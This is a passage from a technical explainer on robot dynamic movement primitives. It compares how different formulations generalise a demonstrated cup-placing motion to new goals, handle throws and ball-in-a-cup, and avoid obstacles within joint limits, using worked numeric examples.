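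Changing the goal during the motion is even harsher. If someone slides the book under the coaster as the cup reaches the top of its lift, the forcing term jumps from 17.3 to 86.6 and the spring adds another 12.5. The planned acceleration therefore changes instantly by about 82 m/s², more than eight times gravitational acceleration. Filtering the goal, as described earlier, spreads the jump over time, but Saveriano and colleagues point out that it does not remove the over-amplification, because the filtered goal still reaches 0.20 m and k still reaches 5.

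Ijspeert and colleagues discuss two repairs. One divides g − y₀ by the sum of its value in the demonstration and a tiny constant ε, which is added to avoid division by zero. The regression can then fit a motion that starts and ends at the same height, but the amplification remains. In their example, the demonstrated difference is zero and ε is 0.0001, so a new goal 0.01 from the start multiplies the forcing term by 100.

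The other repair replaces g − y₀ with the amplitude A, the distance between the highest and lowest points of the demonstration. For the cup, A is 0.15 m. The goal and the size of the lift can then be set separately. Raising the goal to 0.20 m while keeping A the same gives a peak of 0.33 m, and doubling A with the goal still at 0.12 m gives a peak of about 0.38 m. However, the strict scaling law no longer holds when only the goal changes, and someone has to choose A.

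### The same path in different axes

The scaling law applies to each coordinate separately, so the result also depends on which coordinates the designer picks. Ijspeert and colleagues tested this with a path in the plane that makes a loop on its way from the origin to a goal. They moved the goal to six points spaced 60 degrees apart on a circle, and repeated the test with three versions of the original path.

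When the original goal lay at about 45 degrees to the axes, the six paths looked reasonable. The loop became somewhat distorted for goals close to an axis, and it would collapse for a goal exactly on one. When the original goal lay at about 10 degrees, the results were very different because the demonstration had barely moved along the second axis. A goal 60 degrees further round therefore stretched the path along that axis by a factor of about 5.4 and shrank it along the other to about a third. The two cases used the same equations and the same kind of loop, and differed only in the direction of the demonstration relative to the axes.

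In the last version, they used axes that turn with the task, one running from the start to the goal and the other perpendicular to it. The perpendicular coordinate starts and ends at zero, so g − y₀ is zero and they used the amplitude A instead. They judged these paths the most appealing to the human eye. They also noted that, mathematically, this version only changes the coordinates.

Suppose the cup reached the top of its lift halfway across, at 0.20 m, and the coaster is now moved to a distance of 1.20 m at the same height as before. In the turning axes, the peak stays at 0.25 m if A stays the same, but rises to 0.53 m if A triples along with the distance. Neither the demonstration nor the equations determine which height is right.

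Joint angles are another choice, and the tennis-playing humanoid used them. The scaling law still holds, but it scales the angles, so the hand's path changes in a more complicated way that depends on the arm's posture.

### Adding a shift instead of multiplying

The most widely known alternative comes from Hoffmann, Pastor and colleagues, in *Biologically-inspired dynamical systems for movement generation*. They took the force fields of the frog experiments as their model and built an equation from a sequence of such fields. In the notation used here, it is

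τ²ÿ = K(g − y) − Dτẏ − K(g − y₀)x + K f(x),

where K is the stiffness α_zβ_z, D is the damping α_z, and f is now the weighted average times the phase, with no factor of g − y₀. The arm that placed a cup on a moving coaster, in the experiment described at the beginning, used this modified DMP.

Subtracting the demonstrated motion from the new one shows what the equation does. The forcing term cancels, and for an unchanged start

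y_new(t) = y(t) + c(t)(g_new − g).

The function c(t) is the position of a spring whose target is 1 − x. This target rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a critically damped spring does not overshoot it, so c also rises from 0 to 1. The new path is the old path plus a gradual shift, so raising the coaster by 8 cm must put the peak between 0.25 and 0.33 m. With the constants from the last section, c has reached 0.90 after half a second and the peak is at 0.32 m. A coaster at 0.10 m gives a peak of 0.23 m and one at 0.08 m gives 0.21 m, so the path still lifts upward in each case.

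The term −K(g − y₀)x prevents a jump in acceleration at the start of the motion. The repair with a fixed A also adds a shift, but its spring pulls towards the new goal at full strength from the first instant. For the raised coaster, this causes a sudden extra acceleration of 12.5 m/s². Because the phase x starts at 1, the extra term cancels this pull at first, then lets it build up gradually as the phase falls.

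Hoffmann and colleagues also proved that their equation is invariant under any invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation of the axes, provided that K and D change with them. Two engineers who describe the same task in differently oriented axes will therefore get the same motion. This invariance does not extend to moving the goal, which changes the motion's proportions.

The rule was also compared with human behaviour. People drew curved strokes towards a target on a graphics tablet, and in half of the trials the target jumped 200 ms after they had started. Changing g in the modified equation reproduced how they adjusted. This supports the rule for small corrections in a movement of about ten centimetres, but is little evidence of how people would lift a cup over a much longer distance.

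The rule works poorly over long distances. If the coaster moves to 1.20 m, the sideways shift is 0.80 m, twice the size of the original motion, and most of it happens early. The cup has covered 0.92 m by the top of its lift, instead of half the distance, and the shift alone reaches 2.3 m/s within the first fifth of a second. Koutras and Doulgeri (2020), in *A novel DMP formulation for global and frame independent spatial scaling*, derived the same additive behaviour and found the same early peak in their simulations. They argue that for large displacements the shift dominates and ruins the learned pattern. This is the same kind of distortion that turned the letter "a" into a "u".

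The shape also depends on constants that don't come from the demonstration. In *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives*, Ginesi, Sansonetto and Fiorini (2019) fitted the modified DMP to a single hump and then moved the goal away. Phase decay rates of 2 and 4 both reproduced the original hump and let the phase fade almost completely by the end. After the goal moved, the hump kept its shape reasonably well with a rate of 4, but not with a rate of 2. In another test, the spring's stiffness had a similar effect.

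### Rotating and scaling the whole path

A person who enlarges a drawing and turns the sheet keeps its shape perfectly. Koutras and Doulgeri built this operation into the DMP:

τ²ÿ = α_z(β_z(g − y) − τẏ) + s_g R_g F(x), with s_g = ‖g − y₀‖/‖g_d − y₀,d‖.

Now y, g and y₀ are positions in three dimensions, the subscript d marks the demonstrated values, and F is the forcing term fitted to the demonstration. The rotation R_g turns the demonstrated direction from start to goal into the new one. By the same reasoning as before, the whole displacement is s_gR_g times the demonstrated one. The rule fails only if the start and goal are the same point, which is much rarer than a match in one coordinate.

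Ginesi and colleagues reached the same transformation by starting from invariance. The modified DMP is invariant under linear maps if the forcing term is transformed too, so they rotate and scale the forcing term whenever the goal changes. In their simulations, the paths then almost always coincided, whatever the stiffness or phase rate.

The experiments demonstrate the rule well. Koutras and Doulgeri taught a robot arm to write the letter "R" on a horizontal plane, then had it write the letter about 1.4 times larger on a vertical plane. The original DMP could not store the task because the pen started and ended at the same height. The modified DMP left a gap in the middle of the letter, and the new rule drew it correctly. In a pouring task with a new start and goal, the new rule got the liquid into the cup. The paths from the other two would have spilled it, and the arm could not have followed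 either, because one left its workspace and the other exceeded its speed limits. Ginesi and colleagues taught an industrial arm to move coloured rings between pegs, then transferred the motion to a much smaller surgical robot. The modified DMP produced a path that the surgical robot could not execute, while the rotated and scaled path kept its shape.

The rule works well for the raised coaster. The line from start to goal tilts up by 11 degrees and lengthens by 3%, and the demonstrated peak moves to about 0.29 m. The rule works poorly for the distant coaster because the lift grows with the distance. Both almost exactly triple, and the peak rises to about 0.53 m even though the coaster is no higher than before. If the coaster is half as far away, the peak falls to 0.18 m, and the cup may hit the edge that it cleared in the demonstration.

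Many rotations turn one given direction into another, so one must be chosen. Koutras and Doulgeri recommend the smallest rotation for a free motion. For a drawing on a surface, the rotation must also turn the original plane into the new one. For a task over a workbench, they choose the available axis closest to vertical, so that the height changes as little as possible.

The choice of rotation can greatly change the cup's calculated path. If the coaster is at its old height and distance but on the opposite side of the starting point, the smallest rotation tips the whole path over backwards, and the peak ends up 3 cm below the tabletop. The workbench rotation turns the path around a vertical axis and keeps the peak at 0.25 m, as intended.

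If the coaster is raised to 0.20 m in its original direction, the smallest rotation gives the sensible 0.29 m, but the workbench formula fails. When only the height changes, the available axis closest to vertical lies halfway between the old and new directions and is almost flat. Turning the old direction into the new one about that axis takes a half turn, which flips the lift downward and leaves the demonstrated peak only 1 cm above the table. An engineer could catch this with a few lines of arithmetic, but would have to think to check.

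### Staying close to the demonstrated accelerations

Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri (2022), in *Dynamic via-points and improved spatial generalization for online trajectory planning*, took a different approach. Instead of choosing a transformation, they choose new weights that minimise

Σⱼ ‖ÿ_demo(sⱼ) − ÿ_new(sⱼ)‖²,

the squared difference between the demonstrated and new accelerations, summed over phases sⱼ that here rise steadily from 0 to 1. The motion must start at the new start and end at the new goal, with zero velocity and acceleration at both ends. It can also have to pass through via-points, which are positions that it must visit on the way. If the goal moves during the motion, the method updates the weights again without a jump. On their robot each update took less than 0.8 ms, within a control cycle of 2 ms.

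If the goal is fixed before the motion starts, the resulting motion again has the form y + c(t)(g_new − g), but c rises more evenly. The added accelerations are spread symmetrically over the motion, so c is one half at the halfway point. With the coaster at 0.20 m, the cup rises to 0.29 m. With the coaster three times as far away but no higher, the vertical motion doesn't change and the peak stays at 0.25 m.

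Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri compared the method with the original DMP in simulation and reproduced the three failures described above. In the over-amplification test, the original DMP's path was so large that they had to divide it by 400 to fit it on the plot. They also compared the method with two rules that rotate and scale. Doulgeri had co-written the rotating rule two years earlier. The path for this comparison had a lift larger than the distance from start to goal, as is common in packing. When the goal moved further away at the same height, both rules raised the lift and the speeds with it. Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri see "no good reason" for this if a box has only moved sideways. When the goal's height changed too, both rules kept the shape but tilted it in a way that would look unnatural in picking and placing.

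The table gives the height of the demonstrated peak after each rule has moved it. The third rule uses the smallest possible rotation.

| New coaster | Original DMP | Modified DMP | Rotate and scale | Least change in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m high, 0.40 m away | 0.85 m | 0.32 m | 0.29 m | 0.29 m |
| 0.10 m high, 0.40 m away | 0.10 m (no lift) | 0.23 m | 0.24 m | 0.24 m |
| 0.08 m high, 0.40 m away | −0.05 m | 0.21 m | 0.23 m | 0.23 m |
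| 0.12 m high, 1.20 m away | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.53 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.12 m high, 0.20 m away | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.18 m | 0.25 m |

### What one demonstration leaves open

With the coaster back at 0.12 m and 0.40 m, every column of the table gives 0.25 m. All four rules reproduce the demonstration, apart from small fitting errors, so the demonstration gives no reason to prefer one over another. Convergence doesn't either, because Wensing and Slotine show that rotating, scaling and shifting the whole attractor landscape of a contracting system leaves the system contracting, and the modified DMP also converges. The designer determines what happens at a new goal by choosing the rule, the axes and sometimes the rotation.

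The four columns don't show every option. Ginesi and colleagues note that any invertible matrix could replace their rotation and scaling, and that a diagonal matrix would give something close to the original DMP. Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri note that their method works equally well if it minimises the change in position instead of acceleration. That version would keep the cup near its old path and make most of the correction near the end, so the peak would stay close to 0.25 m even with the coaster on the book.

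A robot's behaviour should not depend on how an engineer oriented the coordinate axes, but this principle alone does not pick out the right rule. On a table, the vertical direction differs from the others because gravity acts along it and the edge of the tray has a fixed height. The rule that rotates and scales the motion treats all directions alike, so it triples the lift when only the sideways distance has tripled.

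Preserving the shape does not suit every task either. Someone who asks for a larger letter "a" wants every part of it to grow, so a rule that multiplies is suitable. When someone moves a coaster further away, they want the cup to travel further but be lifted to the same height, which calls for a rule that adds. Further demonstrations with the coaster in other places could help show which kind of rule a task needs, and the next section covers methods that use such demonstrations.

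Even a suitable rule sometimes needs more information than the goal. In one experiment, Sidiropoulos and Doulgeri demonstrated how to put a small carton into a box 10 cm high, then gave the robot a larger carton and a box 28 cm high. The robot failed when it had only the goal. It succeeded after they used their knowledge of the boxes to add five via-points, 6 cm apart, above the target, which made the carton come down from above.

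This is a serious objection to the idea that a DMP learns how to generalise, because the DMP learns one path and a person decides how to generalise it. In a 2026 survey of the field, Gutierrez and colleagues still describe new targets as a weak point of the original framework.

A person can inspect an explicit rule before the robot moves. Every number in the table comes from arithmetic on one recording, without a robot or simulator, and the formulas cover whole ranges of goals at once. Suppose the cup must rise to at least 0.20 m to clear the edge but no more than 0.40 m because of a shelf. The original DMP meets both limits only if the coaster's height is between 0.113 and 0.140 m, a range of less than 3 cm. The modified DMP meets them for heights from about 0.06 to 0.28 m. An engineer can set these ranges as limits in the software so that the robot rejects any goal outside them.

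That reply is convincing, but it shows only that the designer's assumption is visible, which is a narrower claim than that the method generalises. The assumption can still be wrong. The dip below the tabletop was as easy to predict as any of the good results. The reply also depends on someone making the calculation. As the workbench rotation showed, a rule designed with tables in mind can still turn a path upside down over a table.

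A DMP therefore does well on the second condition. If the goal, size and duration are fixed before the motion starts, a formula gives the change in the planned path, however far the new goal is from the demonstrated one. The designer has to state the rule and the axes along with the goal, because the path depends on them too and the term "DMP" doesn't specify them. If the goal moves during the motion, the path also depends on when and how it moves. An engineer can still compute the path for any given movement of the coaster, but nobody knows beforehand how a person's hand will move it.

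## When keeping the shape of a motion keeps the task successful

Knowing how a path will change is not the same as knowing that the cup will arrive upright, which the third condition requires.

### Pouring and placing

Keeping the shape of the demonstrated movements kept the task successful when Pastor and colleagues had a Sarcos robot arm serve water. A person moved a wearable arm to demonstrate four movements: grasping a bottle, pouring, drawing the bottle back and releasing it. The system recorded the hand's position and orientation 480 times a second but did not record the fingers, whose opening and closing the researchers added afterwards. They then put a bottle and three cups on a table, chose the sequence of movements by hand and gave each movement its goal. To pour into a cup in another place, they changed only the goal of the pouring movement.

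In the coaster experiment described at the beginning, cameras also located the cup, which could start in new places. A program calculated the hand's final orientation for the grasp from its direction of approach to the cup, while the robot copied the orientation for the placing movement from the demonstration. Pastor and colleagues present photographs and plots of the results but no success rates. The experiments therefore show that this kind of transfer can work, but leave open how often it does and over what distance.

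The modified DMP's equations explain why it worked. With the constants used earlier, the shift towards the new goal is 98.5% complete after three quarters of the movement. If the cup is 20 cm from its old place, the bottle spends the last quarter within 3 mm of its demonstrated position relative to the cup. If its tilt is also the same, the water lands where it did before. At the halfway point the bottle is still 2 cm off, so the robot would have spilled the water if the person had demonstrated an early pour. Success in this task depends on the bottle's position and tilt relative to the cup while the water flows, and the rest of the path hardly matters.

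### A throw does not end where the hand ends

In a throw, the place that matters is one the hand never reaches. If a ball leaves the hand at speed v and angle α, and lands at the height of release, it travels

R = v² sin(2α)/9.81

metres, ignoring air resistance. Suppose a robot can hit a basket 2 m away and the basket moves to 3 m. An engineer might enlarge the whole movement by half and keep its duration. The shape survives perfectly, but the release speed also grows by half, so the ball flies 2.25 times as far and lands at 4.5 m.

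One remedy is to learn the relation between the target and the movement from examples. Ude, Gams and colleagues (2010), in *Task-Specific Generalization of Discrete and Periodic Dynamic Movement Primitives*, stored a library of movements, each labelled with a task value q such as the position of the basket. For a new value, their method computes all the settings of a DMP: its weights w, its goal and its duration. It chooses the weights that minimise

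Σₖ ‖Xₖw − fₖ‖² K(d(q, qₖ)).

Here fₖ contains the forces that reproduce example k, and Xₖ contains the bumps and phases that turn weights into forces. The expression sums the fitting problem for one demonstration over the whole library. The factor K makes nearby examples count most. It equals (1 − d³)³ when the scaled distance d between the new task value and the example's is below 1, and zero otherwise. A second method, Gaussian process regression, fits smooth functions that give the goal and duration.

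Ude and colleagues first tested throwing in simulation, with targets spread over an area 4 m wide and 2 m high. For targets that had examples on all sides, the average miss fell from 2.0 cm with examples every 50 cm to 0.13 cm with examples every 12.5 cm.

They trained 20 throws by hand on an industrial arm, using three of its seven joints, and measured where each ball landed. The arm then threw three times at each new target. Inside the area surrounded by the examples, it missed by about 2 to 10 cm. That is good for examples about 50 cm apart, since even repeats of the same throw varied by 2 or 3 cm. But the basket allowed an error of only a few centimetres, so the worse of these throws would have missed. The errors grew near the edge of the training area, and in the accompanying video the robot misses its last three throws at a basket placed there.

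Ude and colleagues compared the library with a single DMP in simulation, generating 45 reaches for a two-joint arm with end points 10 cm apart. The single DMP with a changed goal ended close to the target, but its path was about ten times less accurate than the path from the library. The difference mattered when a full-size humanoid had to reach over the edge of a table. After 25 demonstrations, the library produced reaches that cleared the table. Ude and colleagues say the arm would have hit it if they had adapted only the goal and not the weights.

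The library also compensated for errors in the robot's vision. The measured positions of the hand and of the object it was following differed by 1.6, 4.2 and 7.6 cm along the three axes. The regression corrected much of this error because the training data paired the object's position, as the cameras measured it, with the joint angles that had reached it. This works only while the error stays the same from day to day.

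In the drumming task, the humanoid had to strike a drum and a cymbal with one hand. The researchers demonstrated the movement with the cymbal at ten heights, about 30 cm from lowest to highest, and measured each new height with a ruler. The library changed only the stroke on the cymbal, whereas changing the amplitude of one rhythmic DMP would also have altered the stroke on the drum. Ude and colleagues show this in photographs and plots but give no measured error for the real drumming.

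The method assumes that similar tasks have similar solutions. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run into it, so Ude and colleagues recommend sorting such examples into groups first. The assumption doesn't help outside the library, because once every example is further away than the cut-off, every term in the sum is zero and all weights fit equally well. The DMP is still guaranteed to reach whatever goal it receives, but the examples no longer relate its movement to the basket.

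### Ball-in-a-cup

In ball-in-a-cup, a ball hangs from a cup on a string, and the player jerks the cup so that the ball flies up and lands inside. Lundell, Hazara and Kyrki (2017), in *Generalizing Movement Primitives to New Situations*, used this game because the string length is easy to change but changing it requires a complicated change in the movement.

Researchers guided a KUKA arm once through a game of getting a ball on a 40 cm string into a cup, and fitted one DMP to each of two directions of motion. Even with 55 weights per direction, the copy did not get the ball into the cup, although the string was the same length and the movement had nearly the same shape. The robot then improved the weights by trial and error, with a higher reward the closer the ball came to the centre of the cup. It needed about 80 attempts on average. The researchers repeated this for strings of 32, 35, 38,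 40 and 41 cm, and found that the weights for one length did not work for another.

They then looked for a formula that gives the weights for any string length l. The simplest is a straight line, w(l) = v₀ + l·v₁, and the next is a quadratic, w(l) = v₀ + l·v₁ + l²·v₂, where the vectors v come from the trained weights. They compared these formulas with an earlier model that blends the trained movements in positive proportions. A length counted as a success only if the ball went in five times in a row.

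| Trained lengths | Model | Lengths at which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 38 and 41 cm | Blend | 38 to 41 cm |
| 38 and 41 cm | Straight line | about 36 to 43 cm |
| 32, 35, 38 and 40 cm | Blend | parts of the range, missing some trained lengths |
| 32, 35, 38 and 40 cm | Straight line | parts of the range, missing some trained lengths |
| 32, 35, 38 and 40 cm | Quadratic | about 28.5 to 42 cm |

The blend cannot go beyond its examples, because an average with positive proportions always lies between them. A straight line can, but the true relation is too curved for it to fit over the wider range. The quadratic did best, and Lundell and colleagues note that it was already close to the robot's physical limits. It reached only 3.5 cm below the trained lengths and 2 cm above them, in one game with one varying quantity. An engineer could not have known from the data for two strings that a line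 would fail over a wider range.

### What several demonstrations add

Variation between repeated demonstrations of the same task can also indicate which parts of the motion matter most. If a person places the cup twenty times, the height of the lift may differ by several centimetres while the final height hardly changes, which suggests that the final height matters more.

Probabilistic movement primitives build on this inference. They describe the path as a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions, without the spring used in dynamic movement primitives, and give the weights a Gaussian distribution. To make the path pass through a new point, the method conditions this distribution on that point, as one updates a forecast after a measurement. Within the demonstrated range, the resulting movements vary as the person's did.

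Outside that range the Gaussian assumption can do damage. If the end point has to move by Δ, conditioning moves the expected height of the peak by

ρ(σ_peak/σ_end)Δ,

where the σs are the standard deviations at the two points and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the peak varied by 2 cm across the demonstrations, the end by 1 mm, and the correlation was 0.3. Raising the coaster by 8 cm then raises the peak by 48 cm. This resembles the over-amplification of the original DMP, except that here it comes from the person being *consistent*. Zhou (2020), in *Learning Generalization and Adaptation of Movement Primitives for Humanoid Robots*, plots a reaching movement with the same fault: a slightly displaced target produces an abnormal path, whereas a DMP adapts smoothly.

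A small correlation may also arise by chance when there are only a few demonstrations. In *Kernelized Movement Primitives*, Huang, Rozo and colleagues (2019) fitted a probabilistic primitive with 42 weights to five examples of the letter "G". Five examples cannot determine how 42 weights vary together, so the researchers had to add an artificial term to make the calculation possible.

Their own method, the kernelized movement primitive, replaces the bumps with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For a new input s*, the expected output is

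k*(K + λΣ)⁻¹μ.

The vector μ contains the average demonstrated outputs, and Σ contains their variances. K contains the similarities among the demonstrated inputs, k* contains the similarities between those inputs and s*, and λ sets how much weight the variances get. The result stays close to the demonstrated average where the demonstrations varied little, and may depart from it where they varied a lot. Adding a via-point means adding an entry with a very small variance.

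The input can be something other than time. Huang and colleagues used the positions of a person's two hands as the input for a robot that helped with soldering. After five demonstrations, they changed where the robot handed over the circuit board, picked up a magnifying glass and held it for the person. They adapted the movement to the new places with two via-points and a new end point.

Outside the range of the demonstrations, the robot's motion depends on the kernel. With the Gaussian kernel that Huang and colleagues used, similarity falls to zero as the hands move away from every demonstration. The predicted position then also falls to zero, so the robot heads for the origin of its coordinate system, which the engineer may have placed anywhere.

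Zhou's alternative, the via-point movement primitive, returns to an idea from DMPs. It writes the path as

y(x) = h(x) + f(x),

where h is a simple path from start to goal and f is the learned offset from it. If a via-point is plausible under the demonstrated distribution, the method conditions f on it. Otherwise it leaves f alone and bends h. Suppose the tray has a higher edge and the cup must pass through 0.35 m instead of 0.25 m at the halfway point. With a straight h, the simple path is at 0.11 m there and the offset is 0.14 m, so the new h has to rise to 0.21 m before it comes down to the coaster. The assumption is that the offset remains appropriate however far h moves. This is a reasonable default, and it works with a single demonstration, but it is no more than a default. Zhou grants that there is no proof that the paths a DMP generates for new targets are correct, and the same holds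 for paths through new via-points. A person or a program also has to know that the edge is higher.

### Recording the motion relative to several objects

A different approach is to record each demonstration several times over, once from the viewpoint of every object involved. The coordinate system attached to an object is called its frame. In the cup task, one frame could sit at the cup's starting place and another on the coaster. A task-parameterized model fits a separate distribution in each frame. When the objects move, it carries the distributions along and combines them, giving more weight to the frame in which the demonstrations agreed more closely. For a height, with predictions h₁ and h₂, the combination is

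h = (h₁/σ₁² + h₂/σ₂²)/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose the person varied the coaster's height with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The cup's final height then varied by 4 cm measured from the starting place, but by perhaps 5 mm measured from the coaster. If the coaster now rises from 0.12 to 0.20 m, the coaster's frame largely determines the cup's final height, and the cup arrives at 0.199 m.

Now suppose that every demonstration used the same flat table. The final height varied by 5 mm in both frames, so the two frames receive equal weight. The starting frame gives a final height of 0.12 m and the coaster frame gives 0.20 m, so the robot tries to put the cup down at 0.16 m, which is 4 cm below the coaster's surface. *Interactive incremental learning of generalizable skills with local trajectory modulation* (Knauer, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure in a ring-loading task.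 Because people demonstrated the task on only one table, the model did not generalise to tables of other heights.

The model treats features that are similar across demonstrations as important, but they may be similar only because nobody varied the table. More demonstrations on the same table would then reinforce the error.

Knauer and colleagues let a person correct the robot by pushing its arm while it works. The system stores a via-point when the push exceeds a set force, the arm has moved a set distance from its plan, or the person presses a button. It attaches the via-point to the nearest object with a very small variance, without retraining the whole model. If the correction at the coaster has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the formula above puts the cup at 0.197 m instead of 0.16 m. The correction also moves with the coaster, so the person does not have to repeat it at the next table.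 To include a new object, the system adds an empty model with a very large variance, which has almost no influence until someone adds via-points to it.

The nearest-object rule is also an assumption. If a person pushes the cup higher to clear the edge of the tray, and the coaster is the nearest object with a frame, the high point of the path will move with the coaster. If someone then moves the coaster 20 cm further out, the cup may hit the edge before it rises. *MOMO* (2026) extends this work by letting people adapt movements through spoken or written language and a graphical interface, as well as by touch. This makes corrections easier to give, but someone still has to notice that one is needed.

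Zhou points out a more basic restriction, which is that an engineer has to know how many frames a task needs and where they belong, and that some task values, such as the length of a string, have no frame.

### A test for a new task

These cases suggest a test to apply before running the robot. Let S(q) be the set of motions that succeed in situation q, and let T be the change that the primitive makes to a motion when the situation becomes q′. The demonstrated motion m succeeded in q, so it belongs to S(q). The test is whether T(m) belongs to S(q′).

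We can test whether success carries over by listing everything it depends on, including forces such as gravity, and applying the transformation T to each item. If the results match the new situation, success carries over. Any item that does not match needs a separate check.

If the whole tray moves 30 cm to the left, the start, the edge and the coaster move with it, and gravity stays the same. Every rule in the previous section shifts the path by the same 30 cm, so the cup clears the edge exactly as before.

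When only the coaster moves away, the edge stays where it was, so it does not move to match a path that has been stretched or shifted. The engineer has to compare the cup's new height above the edge with the height the cup needs.

When the same motion runs twice as fast, the path still clears the edge. But gravity stays the same, so an empty cup may arrive safely where a full one would spill.

If the basket moves from 2 m to 3 m, making the throw 1.5 times as large without changing its duration fails, because every acceleration also grows by half while gravity stays the same. By the scaling law from the previous section, a throw k times as large keeps the same accelerations if it takes √k times as long. The throw should therefore be 1.5 times as large and take 1.22 times as long. The release speed then grows by a factor of 1.22, and the ball lands at 3 m.

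If the string shortens from 40 to 32 cm, the same reasoning suggests multiplying the successful movement by 0.8 in size and 0.89 in duration. The ball would then follow a smaller copy of its old path, though only approximately, because the cup does not shrink. Lundell and colleagues fitted formulas to the weights and did not test this rule, so its value in practice is unknown.

The last two cases show that adjusting a DMP's size and speed settings can sometimes make a task succeed in situations far beyond those in its examples, if someone understands the physics well enough to set the two together. No such simple law covers every change in pouring, drumming on a raised cymbal or reaching over a table, so the robot needs examples or corrections to handle the rest.

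The test is stricter than necessary because it flags an error of a centimetre even when the coaster is wide enough to allow it. A motion that fails the test may therefore still succeed at the task.

A DMP therefore meets the third condition only in part. Its equations preserve success when a change affects the motion and everything relevant to the task in the same way. For other changes, success depends on knowledge that one demonstration does not contain. Methods that learn from several demonstrations are reliable mainly where those demonstrations varied the conditions that matter to the task. Judging whether a change preserves success also requires a complete list of what is relevant. If a tray moves 30 cm to the left, the adapted motion should still succeed unless the arm cannot reach that far or a bottle is in the way, so the list must include the arm's reach and any obstacles.

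## Obstacles, joint limits and contact

Suppose a bottle stands halfway between the cup and the coaster. The plan still converges to the coaster, but the path may go through the bottle. Control engineers therefore distinguish stability from safety. A motion is stable if it approaches its goal and stays there, and safe if it never enters a forbidden set, such as the positions in which the cup would touch the bottle. The arm can also stay safe without delivering the cup, for example by never moving.

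Ijspeert and colleagues give an example of a stable but unsafe motion. A three-dimensional DMP runs from the origin to a goal at (1, 1, 1), with a spherical obstacle at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The unmodified path goes through the obstacle and comes to rest at the goal. The convergence proof does not rule this out, because the obstacle does not appear in the equations.

### Steering around an obstacle

Hoffmann and colleagues put the obstacle into the equations. They started from a model of how people steer around things:

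φ̇ = γφe^(−βφ).

Here φ is the angle between the hand's velocity v and the direction from the hand to the obstacle. Turning the velocity at this rate without changing the speed takes an acceleration at right angles to v, so the term they added to the modified DMP is

p = γRvφe^(−βφ).

The matrix R rotates v by 90 degrees, away from the obstacle, in the plane that contains both. With their constants, γ = 1000 and β = 20/π, the steering rate peaks at 58 radians per second when the hand is heading 9 degrees to one side of the obstacle. The rate falls to 5 at 45 degrees and to almost zero at 90, so a hand that has already turned aside is barely steered any further.

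They tested the term on the Sarcos arm that placed a cup on a coaster. Cameras tracked a blue ball and the green coaster 60 times a second and fed both positions into the equations during the movement. The arm hit a ball in its path when the term was off, but went around it when the term was on. With the term on, it also swerved away from an approaching ball and still reached the coaster. Pastor and colleagues describe a similar test. Neither paper reports how close the arm came to the ball.

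The proof that the hand still arrives uses the energy of the spring,

E = ½(g − x)ᵀK(g − x) + ½vᵀv.

A push p at right angles to the motion does no work, so it drops out of dE/dt. Once the forcing term has faded, dE/dt = −vᵀDv, and damping removes energy until the hand rests at the goal. This holds for any number of fixed obstacles. Not every added term has this property, and *Learning Generalisable Coupling Terms for Obstacle Avoidance via Low-dimensional Geometric Descriptors* (2019) warns that such terms can endanger a DMP's stability. For moving obstacles, Hoffmann and colleagues measure velocity relative to the obstacle. The push can then do work, so the proof fails, though they point out that in most cases the obstacle will eventually leave or stop.

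The proof that the hand reaches the goal does not guarantee that it avoids collisions. The proof holds for any value of γ, including zero, which switches the avoidance term off, and negative values, which steer the hand into the obstacle. Pastor and colleagues print the axis of rotation with the opposite sign, presumably a misprint, since their formula as written would turn the hand towards the ball. The proof would still hold with that sign.

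The formula also contains no distances or sizes. A cup 8 cm across and a ball 10 cm across touch when their centres are 9 cm apart. To miss the ball from 20 cm away, the hand carrying the cup has to head at least 27 degrees to the side of the ball's centre, and from 12 cm away at least 49 degrees. The term gives the same push at both distances. When the hand heads exactly for the centre, the push is zero. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this case in their simulations by shifting each goal slightly off the line through the start and the obstacle. It matters little in practice, because small errors move the heading off the centre. If the hand started one degree off, the steering term alone would turn the heading to 30 degrees in about 14 milliseconds.

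The constants γ and β are a further assumption, since the researchers set them by hand. *Learning and Generalisation of Primitives Skills Towards Robust Dual-arm Manipulation* (2019) instead estimates them from human demonstrations, and says that γ sets how abruptly the robot swerves and β how sensitive it is. Pastor and colleagues give β as 20 instead of 20/π. If both values assume angles in radians, this change lowers the peak steering rate from 58 to 18 radians per second and the angle at which it occurs from 9 degrees to 3.

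Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020), in *Volumetric Obstacle Avoidance Using Dynamic Potential Functions*, point out that ignoring distance can make the motion oscillate. They also note that the rotation makes sense only in two- or three-dimensional space, so the term can steer the hand but not a set of joint angles. An elbow could still hit the bottle. Their alternative is a potential,

U = λ(−cos θ)^β ‖v‖ / C(x)^η,

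where C is zero on the obstacle's surface and grows with distance, θ is the angle between the velocity and the outward direction from the surface, and λ, β and η are constants. The potential acts only while the robot approaches, and it grows without limit at the surface. It handles objects with volume, and they tried it on an industrial arm, a surgical robot and a mobile robot among moving obstacles. But potential fields can trap a motion before it reaches the goal. The steering term therefore comes with a proof of arrival but none of clearance, while potentials repel more strongly near the surface and lose the proof of arrival.

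### Limits of the joints and motors

The arm may be unable to make the movement needed to avoid the bottle. At a hand speed of 0.4 m/s, the steering term alone can require an acceleration of 23 m/s², more than twice that of gravity.

A plan for the hand's motion also does not show what the joints must do. For example, suppose the plan moves the hand of an arm with two 0.40 m links straight outwards from the shoulder at a constant 0.4 m/s. The elbow has to open at 1.5 radians per second when the hand is 0.60 m from the shoulder, and at 6.3 radians per second when it is 0.79 m away. At 0.80 m the arm is straight and can reach no further.

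Torque also depends on the load. The DMP can produce the same plan for a full jug of 2 kg and an empty one of 0.5 kg. But at a horizontal distance of 0.60 m from the shoulder, the full jug adds about 12 newton metres to the shoulder torque needed to hold up the arm, while the empty one adds about 3.

Slowing the plan reduces the speeds and accelerations, but the motion still passes through the same positions, so it does not help when a joint cannot turn far enough. It also does not reduce the torque needed to hold the jug still. In these cases, the path or the load has to change. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a method by Shaw and colleagues that keeps a DMP within such constraints by adjusting the weights of the forcing term, using a barrier function of the kind explained below.

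### Why positions do not determine force

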